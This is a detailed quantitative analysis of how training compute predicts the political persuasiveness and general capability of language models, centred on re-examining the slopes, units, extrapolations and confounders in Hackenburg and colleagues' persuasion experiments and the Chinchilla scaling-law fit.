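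The size of the effect follows from the formula for a fitted slope, which is the covariance of compute and persuasion divided by the variance of compute. (Compute here means its base-10 logarithm.) Random errors don't change the covariance on average, but they add to the variance. If V is the variance of true compute across the models and E is the variance of the errors, then

fitted slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + E)

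The same errors distort the estimated slope more when the models are closer together in compute, because V is smaller. The next table assumes a true slope of 1.59 pp and errors with a standard deviation of 0.48 units, or a factor of three.

| Standard deviation of true compute | Share of the true slope that remains | Fitted slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 units | 84% | 1.34 pp |
| 0.5 units | 52% | 0.83 pp |
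| 0.25 units | 22% | 0.34 pp |

The spread in the first row is about the same as that of the study's 12 chat-tuned models, though the compute for those models comes from published parameters and tokens, so their real errors are much smaller than the errors assumed in the table. The spread in the second row is close to the 0.45 units for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 in the study's figures. With errors of this size, a researcher who compared only frontier models could underestimate a real effect by about half.

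Random errors in the compute estimates seem to explain at most part of the gap between the two slopes Hackenburg and colleagues found, 0.32 pp among developer post-trained models and 1.83 pp among chat-tuned ones. Five of the seven developer post-trained models have estimated compute, if the two versions of GPT-4o count separately, and the listed figures for all seven have a standard deviation of 0.95 units. If all five estimates deserved a "Likely" grade, the fitted slope would be about 70% of the true slope, making the true slope about 0.45 pp. If all five were "Speculative", the true slope would be about 0.9 pp. These are rough calculations for a small group of models, and the study's 95% interval for the 0.32 pp slope runs from −1.18 to 1.85 pp.

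Errors in estimated compute that aren't random can make the slope steeper or flatter. For example, OpenAI's post-training may have improved both GPT-4o's benchmark scores and its ability to persuade. A compute estimate based on those scores would then be too high. If the other models were smaller and less persuasive, this would tend to make the slope steeper, because some of the effect of post-training would look like an effect of scale. The same error could make the slope flatter if the other models were larger but no more persuasive.

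## Why is compute put on a logarithmic scale, and what does a slope on that scale mean?

Grok-3, the largest model in the persuasion study, had about 64,000 times the pre-training compute of Qwen1.5-0.5B, the smallest. On a linear axis one metre long with Grok-3 at the far end, 12 of the 17 models would sit within the first 1.4 centimetres. A line fitted to that graph would depend mostly on the other five.

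The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to equal it, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. On this scale, the study's models range from 21.9 to 26.7 at fairly even intervals.

The main justification for a logarithmic scale is that the known scaling laws concern ratios of compute. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. The scale also spreads the values out conveniently, but that wouldn't justify it alone. If persuasiveness depends on whatever makes a model better at predicting text, ratios are a sensible first guess there too, but the persuasion data have to support it.

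### What the slope means

The study's equation for a straight line on this scale is

effect = a + b × log10(C)

Here C is pre-training compute, a is a constant and b is the slope, in pp per factor of ten. Multiplying C by k adds b × log10(k) to the effect, whatever the starting value of C. With the pooled slope of 1.59 pp, doubling the compute adds 1.59 × 0.301, or 0.48 pp. Gaining one point takes 10^(1/1.59), or about 4.3 times the compute. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 2.13 pp, which gives 0.32 to 0.64 pp per doubling and 2.9 to 8.6 times the compute for a one-point gain.

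A straight line on a logarithmic compute scale means that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. Each increase takes ten times as many operations as the one before, so the gain per operation shrinks. The table shows what the line implies if a developer adds 10^24 FLOPs to each of three models.

| Starting model | Pre-training compute | Predicted gain from 10^24 more FLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- |
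| Llama3-8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.60 pp |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.018 pp |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 0.0015 pp |

The gain per extra FLOP is b / (C × ln 10), or about 0.69/C, so it is a tenth as large for a model with ten times the compute.

Slopes from different papers need converting to the same units before comparison. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, tested short written messages from 24 models on almost 26,000 US adults. Their slope of 1.26 pp is per unit of the natural logarithm, a factor of 2.718, so it can't be compared directly with 1.59. Per factor of ten in parameters, which they measured instead of compute, their slope is 1.26 × 2.303, or 2.90 pp.

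How the slope of 2.90 pp per tenfold increase in parameters converts to compute depends on how much text the models trained on. If they all trained on the same amount, ten times the parameters would mean ten times the compute, and the slope would stay at 2.90 pp. If the text grew in proportion to the parameters, ten times the parameters would mean a hundred times the compute, and the slope would be 1.45 pp per tenfold increase in compute. The later study's slope of 1.59 pp lies between the two. These slopes give little support to the suggestion by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 that conversations could gain more from scale than static messages do.

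### How the study fitted the line

In the first of the regression's two stages, the researchers estimated one treatment effect for each model in each of the three studies. They compared the final opinions of people who talked to the model with those of a control group, adjusting for everyone's initial opinions. They left out model versions they had trained specifically to persuade. This gave 22 estimates for 17 models, because four models appeared in more than one study.

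The second stage treats those 22 estimates as the data points:

effect = a + (adjustment for the study) + b × log10(C) + error

This is a meta-regression, a regression whose data points are themselves estimates with known uncertainty, so more precise estimates get more weight. The researchers used a "robust" version, which normally means one that limits the influence of outliers. It is also Bayesian, so it produces a distribution of plausible slopes. The reported 1.59 pp is the mean of that distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

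The adjustments for each study, called fixed effects, matter because the studies differed in more than their models. The part of study 1 used here covered ten political issues, while studies 2 and 3 drew on 697, and study 3 tested only recent proprietary models. If people had been easier to persuade in study 3, the difference would have appeared as an effect of compute in a regression without adjustments. The fitted adjustments relative to study 1 are small, at −0.14 pp for study 2 and +0.94 pp for study 3. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o appeared in all three studies and had effects of 8.43, 8.45 and 8.62 pp, so the studies seem comparable.

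The published equation has a problem with units. Hackenburg and colleagues report a constant of 1.39 for all models together and label the compute variable only as "log10(flops)". For Llama3.1-405B in study 1 (listed as Llama3-405B in the study's compute figures), compute is 3.645 × 10^25 FLOPs, which has a logarithm of 25.56. The equation therefore gives 1.39 + 1.59 × 25.56, or 42 pp, but the observed effect was 8.70 pp.

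The equation works if C is in units of 10^21 FLOPs, the unit used in the study's list of models. The compute is then 36,450 units, whose logarithm is 4.56, and the prediction is 1.39 + 1.59 × 4.56, or 8.6 pp. It is fairly safe to infer that the researchers used this unit, because it gives predictions that are on average within 0.02 pp of the observed effects across all 13 estimates in study 1. With units of 10^20 or 10^22, the predictions would be off by about 1.6 pp.

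Changing the unit of compute changes the line's constant but not its slope of 1.59. The constant is 1.39 when compute is measured in units of 10^21 FLOPs, and about −32 when it is measured in plain FLOPs. The 1.39 is therefore the predicted opinion shift, in percentage points, for a model trained with 10^21 FLOPs, about a seventh of the compute used for the smallest model in the study.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, found 15 that don't describe how they counted training FLOPs or parameters. Miscounting by the same factor for every model doesn't change the slope on a logarithmic scale, but miscounting by a factor that varies with model size does, as when the vocabulary layer is miscounted in very small models.

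### Straight line or curve?

Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted a generalised additive model, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data. They compared this curve with the line using leave-one-out cross-validation. The procedure removes one estimate, fits the line or curve to the rest, and records the logarithm of the probability density that the fit assigns to the removed estimate. It repeats this for every estimate and adds up the results, and a higher total means better predictions.

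| Models | Estimates | Better predictor | Difference in score | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat-tuned | 12 | Curve | 2.48 | 1.33 |
| Developer post-trained | 10 | Line | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| All | 22 | Line, barely | 0.51 | 2.54 |

The researchers kept the line in all three cases because the curve was never significantly better. For the chat-tuned models, the curve's lead is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about two. The normal approximation in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* gives a probability of about 97% that the line is the worse predictor.

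That probability is probably too extreme. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) showed that the usual standard error is often too small, and that the method can't reliably detect small differences with few observations. There are only 12 here. Aki Vehtari, who co-wrote that paper, gives a rule of thumb in his online *Cross-validation FAQ* (2020) that a difference below 4 is small, and that the standard error is worth checking only for larger differences. All three differences in the table are small by that rule. A lead of 2.48 over 12 estimates means that the curve gave each missing value a density about 23% higher, on a geometric average.

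The result for the developer post-trained group is less informative than its standard error suggests. The group's line is almost flat and its ten points scatter widely around it, so the comparison mainly shows that fitting a curve instead of a straight line doesn't help with such data.

The researchers' choice of a line has some support, because they had pre-registered the analysis of all models, where the line and the curve perform equally well. A single slope is also much easier to report than a curve, and Vehtari accepts choosing the simpler model when predictions are similar and complexity has a drawback. But he also warns that preferring the simpler model doesn't show that the extra effect is zero, since the effect may just be too small to improve the predictions. He often finds it more sensible to fit the larger model and examine the effect there.

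The individual estimates for chat-tuned models roughly follow a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. The three smallest Qwen models were 0.6 to 1.3 pp less persuasive than the group's own line predicts. Qwen1.5-32B and Llama3-70B, which had more compute, were 1.6 and 0.6 pp more persuasive than predicted. Llama3.1-405B, which had the most, was slightly below the line in both studies that tested it.

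The line is good enough for describing the models the study tested, since it misses most of the chat-tuned estimates by less than a point. Its shape matters much more outside that range, but leave-one-out cross-validation provides little evidence there, because removing one estimate at a time mostly tests whether a fit can fill a gap between neighbours.

A harder test is to leave out the largest chat-tuned model and predict its result from the smaller ones. An unweighted line through the nine smaller chat-tuned models in study 1 has a slope of 2.45 pp per factor of ten in compute. Extended to Llama3.1-405B, less than one order of magnitude further up the compute scale, the line predicts 10.1 pp. The observed value is 8.70 pp, which is 1.4 pp lower. The prediction has a standard error of about 1 pp, so the difference could be due to chance, but a flattening curve would also put the observed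 value below the line.

### Why the line can't continue forever

The scaling law for loss is a power law, which is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. Each factor of ten in compute removes 11% of the remaining loss, so the steps get smaller. A loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12, and never reaches zero. The persuasion study's equation is a straight line when only the compute axis is logarithmic. Each factor of ten adds another 1.59 pp, and the equation has no upper or lower limit.

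Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, so the effect can't exceed the distance between the control group's average and 100, and the line must eventually flatten. It must also bend at the low end. The line reaches zero at about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs, and below that it predicts that models push people away from the view they argue for. More likely, a very small model would produce text too garbled to have any effect. In the 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues scored messages from 0 to 3 for being legible, on topic and on the assigned side, and estimated that models averaging 2 or less didn't persuade at all.

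The upper limit of the outcome scale, 100, is too far away to matter in practice. In study 1, people who talked to a model ended at about 64 on average. If the models had moved them by about 7 points, the control group was at about 57, which leaves room for an effect of 43 pp. The line would reach an effect that large at around 10^47 FLOPs.

So the argument is about whether something else flattens the line sooner, and there are two main candidates. The first is human psychology. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that put hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, but their own data suggest that those limits are not close. When they combined the most persuasive models, prompts and training methods, the average effect was 15.9 percentage points.

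The other candidate is the models. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models' advantage shrank towards zero, and was no longer statistically significant, once they adjusted for how well each model scored on writing legible, on-topic messages. The frontier models of the time already had perfect scores, so the researchers concluded that returns to size might soon reach a ceiling, at least for static messages. They inferred this from the mechanism, as the data showed no sign of a bend and adding squared and cubed terms to their line didn't improve the fit. A conversation also gives a model more chances to use its abilities than a 200-word message does.

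### Ten and a hundred times the compute

Hackenburg and colleagues extended their line beyond the largest models to predict that ten times the compute of current frontier models would add 1.59 pp to a frontier baseline of 10.6 pp, and a hundred times would add 3.19 pp. These predictions are one and two times the slope (the extra 0.01 is rounding), so their accuracy depends on the slope and the assumption that it continues.

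| Slope used | Gain from 10 times the compute | Gain from 100 times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13) | 3.18 pp (2.14 to 4.26) |
| Chat-tuned | 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25) | 3.66 pp (2.84 to 4.50) |
| Developer post-trained | 0.32 pp (−1.18 to 1.85) | 0.64 pp (−2.36 to 3.70) |

The intervals in the table account for uncertainty about the slope's value but assume that the slope stays constant. The best evidence for a constant slope comes from the chat-tuned models, the largest of which had 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. A hundred times Grok-3's compute would exceed that by more than three orders of magnitude. Within the tested range, the pooled line overestimates Grok-3 by 2.3 pp, though it underestimates GPT-4.5 by 1.7 pp in study 2.

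Even a slight bend in the line would noticeably change predictions beyond the study's range. If persuasion rose in proportion to the fall in loss under Kaplan and colleagues' curve, with the same average slope of 1.59 percentage points per factor of ten across that range, each factor of ten would add 11% less than the one before. The next factor of ten in compute would then add about 1.1 points, and a factor of a hundred about 2.1 points, a third less than the straight line predicts. With 22 noisy estimates, it would be hard to tell this curve from a straight line.

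The researchers used the extrapolation to argue that post-training matters more than scale, because the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 pp with the same estimated compute. This argument would be stronger if the curve flattened, because the gains from scale would be smaller, and weaker if the slope were steeper. At 1.59 pp per factor of ten, a gain of 3.50 pp would take about 160 times the compute, but the slope's 95% interval gives a range of 44 to almost 1,900 times. If the pooled line holds, the claim that post-training had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in compute is therefore fairly secure, but the same claim about a hundredfold increase could still be wrong.

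## How well does compute predict how persuasive a model is?

Pre-training compute predicts persuasiveness well among models with the same post-training but poorly among commercial models. Most of the evidence comes from the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, because they tested models with very different amounts of compute on the same task.

### What the experiments measured

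The researchers ran three online experiments with adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, counting people once for each experiment they joined. Judging by account IDs, 42,357 separate people took part.

Participants first rated their agreement with a political position on three scales from 0 to 100. Most of them then had a text conversation with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of it. Participants could leave after two exchanges and had to stop after ten, and the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again on the same scales. A model's effect is the difference in final agreement between the people who talked to it and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

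The positions covered 707 issues in areas such as healthcare, immigration, taxation and national security, and were balanced between left-leaning and right-leaning. The researchers also randomly varied the models' instructions, telling them, for example, to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or present facts and evidence.

### The slope depends on the group of models

The pooled slope of 1.59 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute (1.07 to 2.13) combines chat-tuned models, whose slope is 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25), with developer post-trained models, whose slope is 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85).

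The chat-tuned models best isolate the effect of scale. A model that has only been pre-trained can continue text but isn't good at conversation, so it needs some post-training before researchers can test how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned each of these models on the same 100,000 general conversations, none chosen for persuasion, so differences in post-training can't explain why the larger ones did better. The table shows the ten chat-tuned models in study 1.

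| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOPs) | Effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7.2 × 10^21 | 1.24 pp | −0.02 to 2.51 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1.68 pp | 0.52 to 2.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5.8 × 10^22 | 3.07 pp | 1.86 to 4.28 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5.44 pp | 4.45 to 6.42 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 × 10^23 | 4.89 pp | 3.88 to 5.89 |
| Llama3-8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 5.24 pp | 4.20 to 6.29 |
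| Qwen1.5-32B | 7.7 × 10^23 | 7.35 pp | 6.28 to 8.42 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.26 pp | 5.13 to 7.38 |
| Llama3-70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.95 pp | 6.80 to 9.10 |
| Llama3-405B | 3.6 × 10^25 | 8.70 pp | 8.09 to 9.31 |

An unweighted linear fit of these ten effects against the logarithm of compute explains about 91% of the variation between them, which is a strong relationship for an outcome as messy as political opinion. But a fit against the logarithm of parameter count explains 89%, so these ten models give almost no reason to prefer compute as the predictor.

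Tuning all the models for chat in the same way still leaves model family as a confounder. Seven of the ten models come from Alibaba's Qwen family and three from Meta's Llama family, and the two largest are both Llama models. The families differ in training data and design as well as scale. The unweighted slope is about 2.7 pp per tenfold increase in compute within the Qwen family and about 2.1 pp within the Llama family. Both are steeper than the study's slope of 1.83 pp, partly because the Llama models fell below the Qwen trend line. If persuasion levels off at high compute, that could explain the shortfall for the two largest Llama models, but not for Llama3-8B, which is about 1 pp below the line in the middle of the Qwen models' compute range.

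For the developer post-trained models, compute accounts for only about 29% of the variation in effects, or 9% after adjusting for differences between the three studies. Part of the drop is expected, because these models cover a narrower range of compute. Their post-training also differs in ways that outsiders can't observe, which could bias the slope in either direction. If the companies with the largest models also had the best post-training, the benefit of post-training would look like a benefit of scale. If a company improved the post-training of a mid-sized model, scale would look less useful than it is.

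The March 2025 version of GPT-4o seems to be a case of the latter. It had the largest effect of any model in the scale analysis, although GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 had more compute. An unweighted slope for the developer post-trained models, adjusted for study, is 0.52 pp with this version and 0.85 pp without it, so a single release can change the slope considerably. The interval around the published 0.32 pp only just includes the chat-tuned slope, but a direct test did find a difference of 1.39 pp (0.11 to 2.72) between the two groups' slopes. The results suggest that compute predicts persuasiveness less well for commercial models, but they don't show that scale has stopped mattering for them.

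### Models with equal compute can differ by several points

Comparing models with about the same compute shows how much their persuasiveness differs for reasons compute doesn't capture. The last column of the table gives the second model's persuasive effect minus the first's.

| Models | Compute (FLOPs) | Main known difference | Effects | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.8 × 10^25 for both | Post-training | 8.62 and 11.76 pp | 3.15 pp (2.32 to 3.99) |
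| Qwen1.5-72B, chat-tuned by the researchers and as released by Alibaba | 1.3 × 10^24 for both | Post-training | 6.26 and 8.68 pp | 2.42 pp (0.8 to 4.0) |
| Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B, both chat-tuned | 7.2 and 7.7 × 10^23 | Parameters, tokens and developer | 5.24 and 7.35 pp | 2.11 pp (0.6 to 3.6) |
| Llama3-405B, chat-tuned, and GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.6 and 3.8 × 10^25 | Post-training and developer | 8.70 and 8.43 pp | −0.27 pp (−1.1 to 0.5) |

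The interval for GPT-4o is from the study. The others are calculated from the models' standard errors and are slightly too wide, because the models share a control group.

Hackenburg and colleagues put the difference between the GPT-4o versions at 3.50 percentage points, but that figure includes conversations in which both versions had extra training for persuasion. Without those conversations, the difference is 3.15 points. This is the fairer figure to compare with the 3.19 points predicted for a hundredfold increase in compute, because that prediction comes only from models without the persuasion training. The two gains are practically equal, which weakens the claim that post-training gained more than a hundredfold increase in compute would.

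In the same experiment, the newer GPT-4o was 1.26 pp more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and 2.72 pp more persuasive than Grok-3, although the study lists those models as having 5.5 and 12 times as much compute. Those compute figures are estimates, and OpenAI hasn't said exactly what it changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, so it is an assumption that they had equal compute. In study 2, GPT-3.5 had the same effect as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, 8.45 pp, although the study lists it as having about a fifteenth of the compute.

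The two Qwen1.5-72B models share a pre-trained model whose compute is known, so comparing them avoids this problem. This comparison is better evidence than the GPT-4o one that post-training can matter a great deal, though the difference is estimated less precisely.

Post-training can't explain the difference between Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B, since the researchers chat-tuned both in the same way. At the chat-tuned slope, their 2.11 pp difference corresponds to about 14 times the compute, but the two models are within 7% of each other in compute. Meta trained its model on 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with 125 for the Qwen model. Training such a small model on that much text probably isn't the best use of compute, which may partly explain the difference. The Qwen models may also have had more suitable data, and some of the difference could be chance. In study 2, a Llama model of the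 same size had an effect of 5.92 pp, which would narrow the gap, although that study used different issues.

Parameter count isn't reliably a better predictor than compute, however. Llama3-70B, which had almost five times the compute of the similarly sized Qwen1.5-72B, was 1.69 pp more persuasive. The chat-tuned slope for compute predicts a difference of 1.26 pp, while the models' similar parameter counts would predict almost none.

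The open model Llama3-405B, fine-tuned on 100,000 ordinary conversations, was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so commercial post-training doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Professional post-training alone doesn't explain why the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive, because the August version had it too.

Training a model specifically to persuade can have an effect similar in size to that of more compute. In study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues applied reward modelling, which favours answers predicted to be persuasive, to two open Llama models. This raised the models' persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points (pp) on average. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from 5.93 to 8.97 pp. That is about level with GPT-4o, which had an effect of 8.55 pp and roughly 50 times as much pre-training compute. Commercial models gained only 0.63 pp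 from reward modelling.

The instructions given to a model mattered more than a tenfold difference in compute. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.60 percentage points on average, compared with 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting the argument to the individual participant added just 0.43 points.

### Does scale matter less for single messages?

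An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers seems at first to contradict the *Science* study. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models of the time were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

This paper is the published version of the 2024 preprint on single messages. In the study, 24 models each wrote three messages on each of ten US political issues, for a total of 720. Most of the 25,982 participants read one message and then rated their agreement with the position it argued for, while a control group read nothing. Twenty-two of the models were open, had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, and received identical fine-tuning. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

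Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by parameters rather than compute. The sizes of the two commercial models were unknown, so they assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Other assumptions, up to and beyond a trillion, gave similar results. The number of pre-training tokens predicted persuasion far less well than parameter count did.

"Diminishing returns" and a "reliable persuasive return to scale" both describe a straight line when scale is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The slopes are also very similar when both are measured against parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 2.90 percentage points for single messages (95% interval about 1.5 to 4.3) and 2.8 points in the conversation study, based on an unweighted line through its ten chat-tuned models.

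The studies' results differ more for the largest models. In the single-message study, neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, but the study's fitted line predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters would be about 4.7 percentage points more persuasive than one that size. Either persuasiveness levels off among the largest models or the estimates for individual models are too noisy to show the difference. Because the data showed no clear bend, the claim that larger models are barely more persuasive rests mainly on comparisons between individual models rather than on the slope of the line.

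In conversation, the same small Qwen model had an effect of 5.44 percentage points, compared with 8.70 for Llama3-405B with the same chat-tuning. That difference is too large to be due to chance. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns* limits its claims to people who see a single AI-written message once, so a larger benefit from scale in conversation wouldn't contradict it.

The single-message study attributed larger models' advantage to task completion, a score for whether a message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. None of the other features it tested (message length, variety of vocabulary, readability, moral language and emotional language) reliably predicted persuasion.

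This explanation is plausible for the smallest models, some of which wrote incoherent or irrelevant text, but it is less certain that it explains the whole slope. The researchers didn't assign size or task completion at random, so something else, such as better training data, could have improved both task completion and persuasion. They said the inference "should be held lightly", and the published abstract calls task completion only a "potential mediator". Even if the explanation is right for short messages, staying on topic is only a minimal requirement for a conversation.

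The effect of size also varied by issue. The slope averaged 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard deviation of 2.0 pp across the ten issues. On affirmative action, messages had fairly small effects and larger models had little advantage. The effects and the advantage of larger models were both greater on veterans' healthcare. A slope estimated from one set of issues may therefore be a poor predictor of the slope for another.

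Researchers have also disagreed about whether conversation adds anything. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial US issues and found that interacting with a model was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues responded in the *Science* study that their larger experiments showed a clear advantage. A static message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 pp, and a conversation with it moved them 2.94 pp further. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 3.60 pp. These results are strong evidence that long conversations persuade UK participants more than static messages do, but they don't show that every kind of interaction helps.

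### Do larger models persuade by making more claims?

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues proposed that models persuade mainly by providing information. They measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts for a sample of messages correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Extra compute could make models more persuasive by helping them recall and use more relevant facts.

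The best evidence on how the number of claims relates to persuasion comes from the instructions, because the researchers assigned them at random. Instructions that produced more claims tended to produce more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77, although the 95% interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Across all experimental conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion, and 75% among developer post-trained models. These percentages combine differences in instructions, post-training and model, so they don't measure how much of the effect of scale comes from additional claims.

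Random assignment also doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, because an instruction to present evidence may change a model's tone, structure and choice of arguments as well as the number of facts. Two of the study's results suggest that the number of facts is only part of the explanation.

- In study 3, models that had to emphasise how many other people agreed with the position made about 12 claims per conversation. Models with the basic instruction made about 4. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims should have added about 2.3 pp, but these models were 0.9 pp less persuasive.
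- Reward modelling added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open Llama models. At the same rate, that would be worth about 0.35 pp, only 15% of the 2.32 pp that the method added.

A model that makes more claims isn't necessarily more accurate. Compute predicts accuracy about as well as it predicts persuasiveness. Accuracy rose reliably with compute among the chat-tuned models but not among the commercial ones. In study 2, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a chat-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5's share was about 13 percentage points lower.

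*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested the information explanation more directly. It compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. Its four experiments comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, some of them world champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

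The researchers didn't estimate a slope for compute, and most of these models have no outside compute estimates. But one of their tests used the same models and changed only how they communicated. The models normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second. In the restricted version, they wrote about 55 words and took 92 seconds, similar to the debaters. This reduced their effect by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5), making them no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching. At the *Science* study's pooled slope, 4.2 pp corresponds to more than 400 times the compute. Training compute was the same in both versions, so a measure of training compute alone would not reflect any of this difference.

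The restriction cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, which implies that each extra claim adds less persuasion than the one before. This is consistent with the observed drop being smaller than the 7.5 pp expected from losing 25 claims at a constant 0.30 pp each, though the two studies may have counted claims differently.

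The result supports the idea that information matters, but it doesn't prove that the number of claims persuades people. Participants who talked to the restricted models said they had learned less and heard weaker arguments, but they also felt less well understood and enjoyed the conversation less. Coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted models while making far fewer claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of fewer than five, compared with 12 for the restricted models. Hackenburg and colleagues said their data can't distinguish between several explanations: each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may treat many arguments as a sign of a strong case.

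### How long the difference lasts

All the slopes describe opinions measured immediately after a conversation or message. In study 1 of the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 experiments, the models' average effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, about 15% of its original size, after a median of ten months.

If every model's effect faded at the same rate, the pooled slope of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute would fall to about 0.6 pp after one month and 0.2 pp after ten months. That is a strong assumption, because the one-month figures come from a single model. In the 2026 study, the AI models were more persuasive than the human persuaders and kept at least as large a share of their effect, so the larger effects did not appear to fade faster.

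## How well does compute predict general capability?

A language model's capability can mean its loss on text, its scores on benchmarks, or its usefulness to people at work. Compute predicts loss very closely when developers build their models the same way. It predicts benchmark scores well within one family of models, such as Llama 2, but much less well across models from different developers. Larger models help people work faster, though the gain from each tenfold increase in compute is small.

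### Equal compute can give different losses

Kaplan and colleagues' curve gives the loss from compute alone. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of parameters (N) and tokens (D). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the losses:

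L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink.

The formula is usually named after Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. Chinchilla had the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but it had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points more than Gopher.

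The published constants contained errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, recovered from the position and colour of the dots in a graph.

| Constant | Published in 2022 | Refit in 2024 | Standard error of the refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
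| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The error in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit had two causes. They had averaged the errors of their training runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop too early, as one of them later confirmed. They had also rounded β down from 0.2849, which inflates the last term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. Their fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas their other two methods and the refit give about 20, which is also roughly the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis in other ways and concluded that its advice on dividing compute holds up.

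Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B, with their nearly equal compute, show what the formula adds.

| | Llama3-8B | Qwen1.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Compute | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs | 7.7 × 10^23 FLOPs |
| Loss from limited parameters (refit) | 0.173 | 0.107 |
| Loss from limited text (refit) | 0.032 | 0.051 |
| Total predicted loss (refit) | 2.022 | 1.975 |
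| Total predicted loss (published constants) | 1.949 | 1.921 |

A loss difference of 0.047 can accompany a large difference in capability. The refit puts Gopher and Chinchilla only 0.026 apart, and their MMLU scores differed by more than 7 points. The formula also gives the least compute that could have reached each loss, which is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs for Llama3-8B and 5.6 × 10^23 for Qwen1.5-32B. The Qwen figure is 4.3 times the Llama figure, a difference of 0.63 orders of magnitude. At the chat-tuned slope, that difference would account for a little over half of the persuasion gap between the two models.

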